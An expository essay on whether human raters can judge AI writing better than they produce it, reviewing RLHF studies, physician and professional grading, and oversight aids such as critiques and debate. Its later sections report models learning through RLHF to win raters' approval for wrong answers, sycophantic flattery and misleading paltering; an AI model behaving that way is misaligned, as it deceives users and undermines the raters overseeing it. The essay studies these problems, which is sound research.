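By these estimates, about four in ten of the WebGPT demonstrators' answers were as good as a typical answer from the model. A rater who could sometimes write such an answer would easily recognise one.

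Removing poor answers may therefore be enough to explain the gain. If so, picking from the answers the imitation model already writes should produce the gain without further training, and the gain should be modest. The WebGPT results fit both predictions. The imitation model wrote every answer that beat a demonstrator's, and the reward model picked each one from 64 candidates. As calculated earlier, selection can produce a gain even when the judge is not very accurate.

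A second possibility is that the demonstrators were hasty or inconsistent. Nakano and colleagues note that a model trained only to imitate inconsistent demonstrators might beat them, by learning their usual habits without their occasional lapses. But WebGPT's imitation model did worse than its demonstrators, by the estimate above. Raters preferred the large imitation-trained summariser's output only 43% of the time, even though the researchers had it choose the most likely word at every step, which removes most of the randomness.

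Haste is harder to rule out. If it explains the gap, people should catch up when they have longer to write or can revise their work. The Reddit summaries probably were hasty, and raters improved such work with small edits. WebGPT's contractors earned a fixed hourly rate, so they had less reason to rush. But 15 minutes is not long to research and write an explanation, and none of these studies tested whether the model's advantage disappeared when people had more time.

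Much of the gain could also come from ability the model acquired in pretraining, the initial training on text from the internet and books. That text includes a great deal of writing by people who write better than contractors do. Training the model to imitate contractors may teach it to answer questions but limit it to their standard, and training on comparisons may then bring out the ability it already had. If so, comparisons should work without many demonstrations, improve performance on tasks for which nobody compared answers, and help larger models more.

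There is some evidence for all three. Anthropic's assistant needed very few demonstrations. The 6.7-billion-parameter summariser did better than the smaller one. Stiennon and colleagues also tested their Reddit models on news articles, which they had not been trained to summarise. A pretrained model shown a few sample summaries scored 4.6 out of 7. One that had also been trained to imitate Reddit summaries scored 4.4, and one further trained on raters' comparisons of Reddit summaries scored 5.25.

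The good answers came from pretraining, but people still had to pick them out. This is consistent with the argument for comparisons, which assumes that the model sometimes writes better than its demonstrators and that raters notice when it does. These experiments show that raters notice when an answer is better than the demonstrators' usual work, but not that they notice when it is better than anything they could write themselves.

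If raters can recognize answers better than any they could write, they should still prefer the model's answers to the best ones they could produce with plenty of time, and specialists should agree with them. The researchers could have tested this by asking WebGPT's demonstrators to spend an afternoon on each question, or to write several answers and submit the best. Meta's later claim that people can give useful feedback on answers better than the best annotators can write needs a similar test.

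A little indirect evidence suggests that judging became harder as the models improved. When Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare two summaries by the same model, the raters agreed with each other 71% of the time if the model had learned by imitation, but 60% if it had learned from human comparisons. The second figure comes from few pairs, so the difference could be due to chance. Training on comparisons also tends to make a model's answers more alike, so even a perfect judge would find them harder to tell apart.

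Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted raters' choices less accurately when both answers had high scores. They list three possible reasons. Better answers may be harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores. Only the first would suggest that raters were nearing the limit of their ability.

### The same raters on both sides

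In the tests of the summariser, of WebGPT against its demonstrators, and of Anthropic's assistant, the final judges came from the same pool as the raters whose choices had trained the model, or followed the same instructions. If those raters shared a bias, the model would learn to satisfy it and then score higher in the test. This happened with the summariser, which learned to write longer summaries and was rated higher for them. The researchers caught the problem only because length is easy to measure, and they could not correct for a preference they had not thought to measure.

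Raters' idea of quality can also change with their instructions. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, raters preferred ones that copied sentences from the original text, so the model learned to copy, and the researchers thought the results were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training raters until they agreed with the researchers, so the 77% agreement rate partly measures how well that training worked. "Better" in their experiment means better according to the researchers, as they acknowledge. That standard may be good enough for a summary of a stranger's dating problem, because any attentive reader can compare the summary with the post.

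The test of WebGPT against popular Reddit answers avoided part of this problem. The researchers hired new contractors, did not show them the detailed instructions, and asked which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more useful. The contractors preferred the model's answers by a larger margin than in the comparison with its demonstrators, but the Reddit answers were weaker than the demonstrators' answers.

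Answers to factual questions can be checked without relying on raters' preferences. Nakano and colleagues also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, written to tempt people into repeating common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. It did better than GPT-3 without the extra training, but worse than people.

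## Recent AI work judged by professionals and by ordinary readers

The people who competed with the models of 2018 to 2022 had mostly written quickly, and the models beat them by modest margins. Newer models have faced stronger competition, including doctors, engineers and lawyers who spent hours on one piece of work, and writers from leading graduate programmes. In several of these comparisons, members of the same profession also judged the work. The newer comparisons therefore come closer to testing whether people can still judge a model's writing when it is as good as their own, or better.

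### How physicians score health answers

In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a large set of health conversations for testing AI models. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, listing what a good answer should contain and avoid. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied these rubrics to the AI summaries in Google's search results, explains the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for misleading or inaccurate content. An answer's score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. The questions in that study had a median of 12 criteria, and about 30% of the criteria described content to avoid.

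OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a language model, usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To check it, OpenAI had physicians make some of the same decisions. Agreement is usually measured here by macro-F1, which averages how well two graders match on the criteria an answer meets and on those it fails. A perfect match scores 1. On 3,000 examples that physicians had graded, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against physicians, and physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

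Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met. Two people marking criteria as met at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed noticeably more often than chance but far from perfectly.

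Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the decisions, so the disagreement did not come from a few unusually strict or lenient doctors. Physicians also disagreed no more on questions where medicine itself is uncertain than on other questions. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information that a doctor would need. A developer could therefore make grades somewhat more reliable by giving physicians complete cases, although missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation.

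Physicians agreed about answers that were clearly good or clearly bad and disagreed about the ones in between. Part of this pattern follows from the pass rates, because an answer that nearly everyone passes leaves little room for disagreement, but Borgohain and Mariathas still found a weaker version of it after allowing for that. Agreement that two answers are both good is also of limited use in training, because if both meet every criterion on the list, the list gives no way to tell which is better.

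Agreement can also depend on which model wrote the answer. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with a similar design, two groups of physicians graded the same answers to 250 cases. About 6% of cases showed low agreement on the three models where the groups agreed most, compared with more than 28% on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both new at the time. This may be because answers from stronger models are harder to judge. The groups may also have wanted different things from an answer, since one consisted mainly of residents (doctors still in training) and the other of more senior physicians.

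### Physicians who write, edit and accept answers

OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers to HealthBench conversations. One group worked without AI, one could start from answers by OpenAI's September 2024 models, and one could start from answers by its April 2025 models. The physicians who worked without AI scored below the models. Those who started from the older answers improved them on average, but those who started from the newer answers did not.

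This is a kind of generation–verification gap. The newer answers scored higher than those physicians wrote alone, on criteria that physicians had written, so the profession judged better than it wrote. But the physicians who wrote the criteria could think about one requirement at a time, while those who wrote the answers had to remember all of them at once. Much of the gap may therefore be the difference between recognising and recalling found in memory experiments.

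A rubric also gives no credit for a good point that its writers did not think of. A model can score higher than any single physician by including more of what physicians collectively know, without anyone having to recognise medical reasoning beyond the profession's own.

The finding that physicians couldn't improve the newer answers is less encouraging for the argument. Those answers still missed points that other physicians had listed. The physicians may not have noticed what was missing, or they may have noticed but introduced as many problems as they fixed. If they didn't notice, they had reached the limit of what they could judge as individual readers, even though scoring with the rubric could still separate better answers from worse ones.

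*Editing with AI* (2025) looked at similar work in more detail. Doctors answered patients' questions by writing from scratch, by editing a model's draft, or by telling the model what to change. They edited only 34 of 144 drafts. Answers written with a model's help were more detailed than those the doctors wrote alone, and doctors often tried to shorten them. A doctor who cuts an answer to make it easier for a patient to read may lose points on a rubric that rewards coverage, so low scores for doctors' own writing may partly reflect a preference for brevity.

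When doctors told the model what to change, reviewers rated its revised answers as less harmful than answers the doctors had edited by hand. The two methods did not differ significantly in accuracy or completeness. If the difference in harmfulness is real, it is weak evidence that doctors are better at saying what is wrong with an answer than at fixing it themselves.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested whether physicians can recognise a right answer they had missed. Each physician answered a multiple-choice question alone, saw a model's answer, and then decided whether to keep or change their own. Their accuracy improved, so they must have switched to right answers more often than to wrong ones. But physicians would also improve by copying a more accurate model without thinking, and the "false reliance" in the title suggests that some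 did something like that.

### Professional work compared blind

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the work of 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, mechanical engineers and film editors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from their own work, each with a finished deliverable such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. The main results use 220 tasks, five from each occupation. Other professionals from the same occupation read each request and ranked a model's deliverable and a human one, without being told which was which.

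A model's success here is much harder to explain by human haste than it was with WebGPT, whose contractors took about 15 minutes to write an answer. The professionals reported spending an average of about 6.7 hours on each of the 220 tasks. The judges spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, about a quarter of the time the professionals had spent doing it.

Two experts judging the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. When GPT-5 lost to a professional, Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate a sample of those cases. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. In about 29%, the expert rated it bad or worse, including roughly 3% rated catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's.

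The best model in the 2025 paper was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with professionals. The top model's rate had risen to about 74% in the researchers' 2026 conference poster on *GDPval*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (23 April 2026) gave 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) gave chess-style ratings from a variant of the test called GDPval-AA. These ratings rank models against one another and do not show how often a model beats a professional.

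A rate of 84.9% implies, by the method used earlier for WebGPT and the summarisers, that only about 7% of the professionals' deliverables would be as good as GPT-5.5's average, if judges are never wrong. The figure for WebGPT's demonstrators was 42%. The true share is probably higher than 7%, because the published rate counts ties in the model's favour. But if the newer models were graded in the same way as the older ones, most of the professionals were choosing work that people in their occupation seldom produce. This is better evidence that people can judge work better than their own than anything from 2018 to 2022.

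This still doesn't prove that the experts can judge better than they can write, because they compared the model's work with a colleague's, not with the best they could do themselves. Their agreement doesn't prove that their judgments are valid either, and it becomes harder to interpret as models improve. If every expert chose the model's work 85% of the time regardless of the task, two experts would agree on almost 75% of comparisons, more than the 71% in the 2025 paper, even if neither could tell which of the model's deliverables were good.

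The experts rewarded appearance as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Claude had the higher win rate, partly because GPT-5 often lost on formatting. When Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work, with much of the prompt about layout, its win rate rose by five percentage points.

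A client may well care about layout, and cut-off text does make a slide worse. But if experts give appearance a lot of weight, a reward model trained on their choices will too. The experts wrote reasons for their rankings, so a developer could count how often they mentioned layout and how often they found a calculation error.

### Poems by ChatGPT and by famous poets

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed 1,634 ordinary readers ten poems each, some by famous poets and some written by ChatGPT in those poets' styles, and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. The readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, and they were more likely to think a human had written a poem when it was by ChatGPT than when it was by a human poet.

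In a second experiment, which Nature Asia summarises, 696 other people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, emotion, rhythm and originality. Those who were not told who wrote the poems rated the AI poems higher than the human ones. People told that a poem was by an AI rated it lower on 13 of the qualities than people told it was by a human, regardless of who had written it. That effect matters less in RLHF, where raters usually know that both answers come from a model.

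Porter and Machery think readers preferred the AI poems because they were simpler. A reader can understand a straightforward poem at once, but may mistake a human poem's difficulty for machine incoherence. PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* notes that imitating the poets probably made ChatGPT's poems closely resemble theirs. In his reply, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis treats the readers' ratings as a poor guide to the poems' quality.

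If Davis is right, the experiment tests the first premise unusually directly, and the readers failed the test. Hardly any of them could have written the human poems, and they preferred weaker work when they weren't told the poets' names. This fits the 2008 ratings of science-fiction haiku, in which students and published poets barely agreed. One could reply that a poem exists to be enjoyed and that these readers enjoyed ChatGPT's poems more. Porter and Machery did not have poets rate the same poems, so the experiment does not show how far trained readers would have disagreed.

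### Trained writers and ordinary readers of prose

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, included both professional and ordinary readers in one experiment. They hired 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 award-winning authors, including the Nobel laureates Han Kang and Annie Ernaux, in passages of up to 450 words. The writers earned $75 a passage and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions, which included 20 samples of each author's work.

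The 28 writers and 516 college graduates with no special training in writing then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. They judged which passage was better written and, in separate comparisons, which came closer to the original author's style, making 10,920 judgments in all. No writer judged their own work.

Later the researchers trained a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors and compared these versions' passages with those by the human writers.

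Chakrabarty and colleagues report most of their results as odds ratios, dividing the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds of picking the human one. Those two odds are inverses of each other, so the ratio (OR) is the square of the ordinary odds, and the share of readers who chose the AI passage is

$$p = \frac{\sqrt{\text{OR}}}{1+\sqrt{\text{OR}}}$$

When trained writers judged the quality of the first set of passages, the ratio was 0.13, meaning they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time.

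| How the model learned the author's style | What readers judged | Trained writers who chose the AI passage | Ordinary readers who chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and 20 samples | Quality of writing | 27% | 57% |
| Instructions and 20 samples | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Further training on the author's complete works | Quality of writing | 58% | 70% |
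| Further training on the author's complete works | Closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The two groups disagreed about the quality of passages from unspecialised models. The writers rejected those passages nearly three times out of four, while the ordinary readers tended to prefer them. In a blind New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI passages. Participants chose to take the quiz, so they are not a random sample, but the figure is close to the 57% in the experiment.

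Hiring more ordinary readers would not have brought their preferences closer to the writers'. The ordinary readers agreed with one another only slightly about quality, with a kappa (the kind of measure used for the wine judges) of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. But 19 ordinary readers and three writers saw each pair of passages. By the formula used for ratings of drawings, the average choice would have a reliability of about 0.62 for the ordinary readers and 0.68 for the writers. The two panels were therefore about equally reliable, and they still preferred different passages.

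Clichés explain part of the disagreement. The higher a detection program rated the likelihood that a passage was AI-written, the less trained writers liked it, partly because such passages contained more clichés. Ordinary readers hardly penalised them. Training the AI on an author's complete works removed most signs of AI writing, and the share of AI passages the detector flagged fell from 97% to 3%.

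The second set is also evidence that trained writers can judge work at their own level. They preferred the AI passage only slightly more often than the human one, so by their standard the two were close in quality. Yet their kappa for quality rose to 0.67, meaning any two of them chose the same passage about 84% of the time. They were therefore distinguishing strong passages from weaker ones, whoever had written them. With only one AI passage for each of 30 authors, the result depends on fairly few texts. Kappa also measures only how much the writers agreed, and their similar training could have given them similar prejudices.

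The improvement between the two sets came from supervised fine-tuning on very good demonstrations, not from preference feedback. Each version of GPT-4o learned to imitate passages by one accomplished author. Touvron and colleagues had argued that imitation limits a model to the level of its most skilled annotators, but that limit matters much less when the demonstrations come from prize-winning novelists. For a style that already exists in print, a developer may gain more from better demonstrations than from better raters.

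### Whose judgments train the assistant

If a developer pooled all the quality judgments from the first set of passages and trained a reward model on them, the model would learn that the AI style was slightly better. Each pair had three judgments by trained writers and 19 by ordinary readers, so the AI passage would win about 53% of the pooled comparisons. If the model were trained on the writers' judgments alone, it would learn that the AI style was much worse. The two groups would cancel out if writers supplied about 24% of the judgments. Pooling hides the fact that nearly all the opposition to the AI style comes from trained writers.

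Ordinary readers are likely to outnumber experts as judges because they cost less. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their writers $7.50 for each comparison of quality and ordinary readers about $15 an hour. *GDPval* reports an estimated cost of $86 for a professional to assess one deliverable, while Lambert puts an ordinary human comparison at a dollar or more. At those prices, $10,000 would buy about 116 professional assessments or several thousand ordinary comparisons.

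Whether a developer should follow professionals or ordinary readers depends on the request. Someone who wants a birthday poem will probably be happier with one that ordinary readers enjoy. A novelist asking for help with a draft may want an assistant that avoids the clichés ordinary readers do not mind. When the question is about chest pain, patients can judge whether an answer is clear, but a physician has to judge whether it is safe. A reward model that learns one average preference for all three requests will serve some of these people badly. If developers recorded who made each judgment, they could weight the two groups differently for different kinds of request.

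Professionals and ordinary readers both preferred the passages GPT-4o wrote after training on an author's complete works, so better writing can please both groups. But ordinary readers' choices alone might not have led a model to write better, because those readers tended to choose the more clichéd AI passages over the writers' work.

A developer can also pay experts once and train an AI judge to imitate them. Patwardhan and colleagues built one for *GDPval* that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. They do not consider it a full substitute, and used human experts for their main results. Even a perfect imitation would judge no better than the experts it learned from, and would miss the same mistakes.

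## Wrong answers that raters approve, and the dispute over whether checking is easier

When raters miss a mistake, training a model on their choices doesn't teach it to avoid that mistake. If answers with the mistake also look better to raters than correct ones, training will make the mistake more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens by measuring how often people approved a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF.

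### Approval and correctness before and after training

Wen and colleagues chose two kinds of task with known answers. In the reading task, a model received a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, along with two possible answers. It chose one and argued for it. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had already determined the right answer. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem. There were 34 tests per problem on average.

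The researchers took small models that had learned by imitation and trained them further with RLHF. For the reading task they tried two reward models. The task-specific model had learned from people's verdicts on answers to the same kind of question. The general model had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own requests. For programming they had too few human judgments, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They based this rule on a pilot study in which people judging programs relied mostly on a few simple tests of their own. The rule's verdicts correlated with a person's at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's verdicts. A program's actual correctness correlated with a person's verdict at only 0.49.

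Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes to judge each reading answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had dismissed candidates who did badly in a trial round. They paid more for correct verdicts and did not tell the raters which model had produced an answer.

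| Task and source of reward | Change in share of answers approved | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

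(The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.)

Correctness barely changed. In the reading task it stayed at about half, which is what guessing between two answers would give. Raters approved more answers even so, and these figures are enough to work out which ones. A verdict is wrong when a rater approves a wrong answer or rejects a right one, and it follows that

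$$\text{change in wrong answers approved} = \frac{\text{change in approval} + \text{change in error} - \text{change in correctness}}{2}$$

where every term is a share of all answers. If correctness did not change at all, wrong programs that raters approved rose by about 14.4 points, which accounts for the whole increase in approval. With the general reward model, wrong answers made up about 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points. With the task-specific one, raters approved more wrong answers and fewer right ones. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen an improvement in all three cases.

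Between 71% and 90% of the raters made more mistakes after RLHF, depending on the task and reward, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people. The raters used all of their three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs, which suggests they had not become lazier. The programming result comes from only ten people, though, and is barely statistically significant.

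Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, while approval rose only a little or fell, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### Three minutes, and a reward model without the passage

A passage of 5,000 tokens is nearly 4,000 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The raters had three minutes, so they could only search it for relevant sentences. Even before RLHF, they were right less than 60% of the time. The people who decided the correct answers had no time limit, so the passage contained what a careful judge needed. The reading result therefore applies to hurried judges, and we can learn little from it about the limits of a careful reader's judgment.

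Wen and colleagues defend the time limit as realistic, because much of the feedback companies use comes from anonymous, untrained people who may spend a minute on it. That is true of some feedback, but WebGPT's raters and the professionals in *GDPval* took far longer. Wen and colleagues also had raters judge one answer at a time, and they acknowledge that other forms of feedback might hold up better. Raters may be harder to fool when they see a good argument for each answer instead of for only one, although seeing both arguments did not help much in the Linda puzzle.

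A more serious objection concerns the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that when they tried to build on the experiment, they found that its code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before the model saw it. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88% did not contain enough to answer the questions. The reward models received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. They were in much the same position as the social scientists whom Jones and Alcock asked to compare calculus answers.

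Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the whole passage to both the reward model and the language model, switched to a newer language model that could read texts that long, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

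Wen and colleagues replied in a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They also said they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real supervision, in which people have no time to check long articles. Their reason for withholding the passage has some merit, since raters often judge without the facts. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither the cut-off texts nor the withheld passage, which makes the set-up hard to defend as a test of ordinary RLHF.

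Part of the original result survives the critique. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would approve the corrected model's wrong answers. They did not rerun the programming task either, and they would be somewhat surprised if cut-off text explained most of the effect there. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The original raters did approve more wrong answers after training, but the size of the increase is a poor guide to what a well-run developer should expect. The rerun is mildly encouraging for such a developer, because ordinary preference data from people judging other tasks moved a model towards correct answers once the model and its reward model both had access to the evidence.

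### Length, confidence and agreement

Other research has looked for features that raters favor whether or not an answer is right. Length is the best documented, and it raised the ratings of OpenAI's summaries. Wen and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Singhal and others in which a reward model had learned from people's votes on answers at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A language model trained to score well with that reward model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

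They also cite findings that people approve flawed answers that are assertive or wordy, or that agree with them. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs, and optimising against a model of their preferences sometimes made answers less truthful. Researchers call the resulting tendency to agree with users sycophancy. When raters write the requests themselves, as Meta's did, an answer that matches the user's beliefs matches the rater's own. Mercier's account of reasoning would predict this preference, since people examine an argument least carefully when they already accept its conclusion.

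In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. Chandna and colleagues say that the known cases of misleading behaviour in products came from optimising for feedback from users, not from paid annotators. The difference matters because a developer can train annotators, check their work and pay them to look things up, while users who enjoy a compliment have no reason to look anything up.

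*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between satisfaction and honesty. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). The study used the top rating to measure user satisfaction, so the result shows a conflict between two measurements. It doesn't establish how many people would have been misled.

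Each of these preferences is sometimes reasonable. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, a confident one may be confident because it is right, and a user's beliefs are often true. The preferences cause problems when a model is optimised to satisfy them, as happened with the sentimental haikus.

### Whether checking is easier in general

Some researchers think such errors are exceptions to a general rule that checking work is easier than producing it. Leike set out the evidence for this rule in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, starting with the computer science problems mentioned earlier, a class called NP. For example, finding an exam timetable without clashes for a large school can be much harder than checking one.

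His other examples come from everyday life. A sport is worth watching only if most of the audience can tell who is ahead and playing well is hard enough to separate the best players from the rest. Buyers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Companies spend much less time assessing employees than the employees spend working, and if the assessments contained no information, promotions and dismissals would be random. Leike also reports that two committees reviewing the same papers for a leading machine-learning conference agreed on whether to accept or reject 77% of them.

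The examples vary in strength. If committees accept about a quarter of papers, two deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so 77% agreement shows a real but moderate ability. That figure measures whether committees agree, and Leike claims only that reviewers can recognise a paper that belongs at the conference, not one that advances science. The sports example depends heavily on the scoreboard. Coaches and journalists predicted free throws hardly better than students did until the ball's flight revealed the result.

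Leike himself names exceptions. Buyers cannot tell without laboratory equipment whether a nutritional supplement contains what its label claims, and he says the market is often flooded with poor products as a result. He also warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to judge than honest work, and that checking a program may be harder than rewriting it if nobody dares to run it.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, disputes the claim that checking a solution is generally easier than producing one. NP problems are by definition those with solutions that are easy to check, so he argues that they can't show checking is easier in general. His counterexample is the question of whether a computer program will ever stop running. Anyone can write a program that stops, such as one that prints a word and ends,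 but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it stops.

A commenter replied that a judge only has to recognise some good work and can refuse whatever she cannot assess. Suppose someone is asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. They can make one twelve inches tall, and anyone can see that it is tall enough. If they bring one a hair's breadth over six inches, checking it takes precise instruments, but the person who asked for it can tell them to make it taller. In the same way, a customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that does not obviously stop.

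Refusal works less well against someone who is trying to hide a fault. A program can look as if it obviously stops but contain a trick that keeps it running, so the judge does not know to send it back. Participants disagreed about how common such cases are. One side argued that reviewing papers is easy partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. The other answered that if errors had terrible consequences, nobody would dare to write papers either.

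RLHF can unintentionally produce hidden faults. It makes a model more likely to write whatever raters approve, so among wrong answers it favours those whose errors raters miss. This would be expected to produce the rise in accepted wrong answers that Wen and colleagues measured. Raters comparing two answers also usually cannot reject both. A developer could tell them to prefer the answer whose correctness they can check, which would reward a model for writing checkable answers, but raters would then sometimes reject a correct answer because it was hard to follow.

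Wentworth's later *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* compares his views with those he attributes to Paul Christiano, whose 2017 paper described the backflipping robot. Wentworth suspects that Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, and he disagrees. If checking were easy, he would expect the world to have far fewer improvements left to make. Ordinary products such as refrigerators and keyboards can have faults their buyers never notice.

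One reply was that checking can be easier than producing and still be hard. A refrigerator with a hidden fault is a counterexample only if building a better refrigerator would take less work than finding the fault, and for most buyers it plainly would not. This is a good defence of delegating work in general but a weaker one of training on comparisons. On the Linda puzzle, people were much better at judging answers than at solving the puzzle themselves, but their choices were still no better than chance. Developers therefore need to measure how accurately raters judge the answers the model now produces, not just whether raters judge better than they write.

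### Wei's five conditions

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), avoids a general rule and asks which tasks are easy to check. Wei, an AI researcher, thinks that the ease of training a model on a task depends on five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
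4. The result of the check follows the quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions as better or worse and does more than pass or fail them.

Sudoku puzzles and many programming problems do well on this list. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some work is harder to check than to produce, such as an essay full of factual claims. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test.

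The list resembles Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for a group to accept a correct solution, but Wei leaves out what the judge has to know, since he mostly has automatic checks in mind. When people do the checking, his first condition is not enough without the fourth, because people can agree on a wrong answer, as they did on the logic puzzles. A rater can rank two paperclip haikus in seconds, but trained and untrained readers may well disagree about which is better.

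Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, marking a mathematics test takes no mathematical skill, and a programmer who has written thorough tests can check any number of programs. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, judging an answer properly took careful reading, but after several people had done that once for each question, a computer could mark any answer instantly. When the researchers trained on those marks instead of on approval, their models became more accurate. This kind of preparation suits questions with one short answer. It would be much harder to prepare for every good answer to a request for a poem.

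### Critiques that point to a flaw

Commenters on both sides of the argument about Wentworth's post agreed that confirming a particular fault is usually easier than finding one. It may be nearly impossible to show that a large program has no security holes, but if someone points to a line and explains how an attacker could exploit it, a programmer can often confirm the problem quickly. Similarly, it takes some work to discover that 8,051 is the product of two smaller numbers, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can check by multiplying.

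Critique assistance applies this to raters. Before a rater decides, an AI model lists the faults it finds in the answer, and she checks whether each one is real. If the nurse overlooks a drug interaction in a long treatment plan, a critique that names the two drugs and quotes both passages would let her apply what she knows about the interaction. A rater who had never heard of it would need a source she could trust. A model can also criticise something that is not wrong.

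Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested a model's critiques in 2022. According to Leike, a co-author, people who read the critiques found 50% more flaws than they found unaided. The task was not hard for people and the model was no better at it than they were, so some of the gain may have come from raters who were not very careful on their own, as Leike suggests. Finding more flaws should lead to better choices between answers, but the 50% figure does not measure how much the choices improve.

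A critic is also useful only if it reports the faults it can detect. Saunders and colleagues therefore measured both how well a model could tell flawed answers from sound ones and how well it could explain the flaws. Leike says the gap between these abilities was surprisingly small but did not shrink as models grew larger, which worried him. If the gap persists, larger critics will still leave out some of the faults they can detect.

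Debate is a related method, in which two sides argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Wen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, and studies from 2023 and 2024 in which debate helped. They add that most research on assisted judging has not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, though Saunders and colleagues did. Ordinary slips are probably easier for both critics and people to find, so results on ordinary answers may overstate how well assisted judging works on answers from models trained with many rounds of RLHF.

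Leike describes a way to measure how much help improves raters' judgments. Researchers make a deliberately worse version of an answer and see how often raters prefer the original, with and without help. Because the researchers made the change themselves, they know which version is better without asking another judge. But the faults they think to insert may differ from those that training produces.

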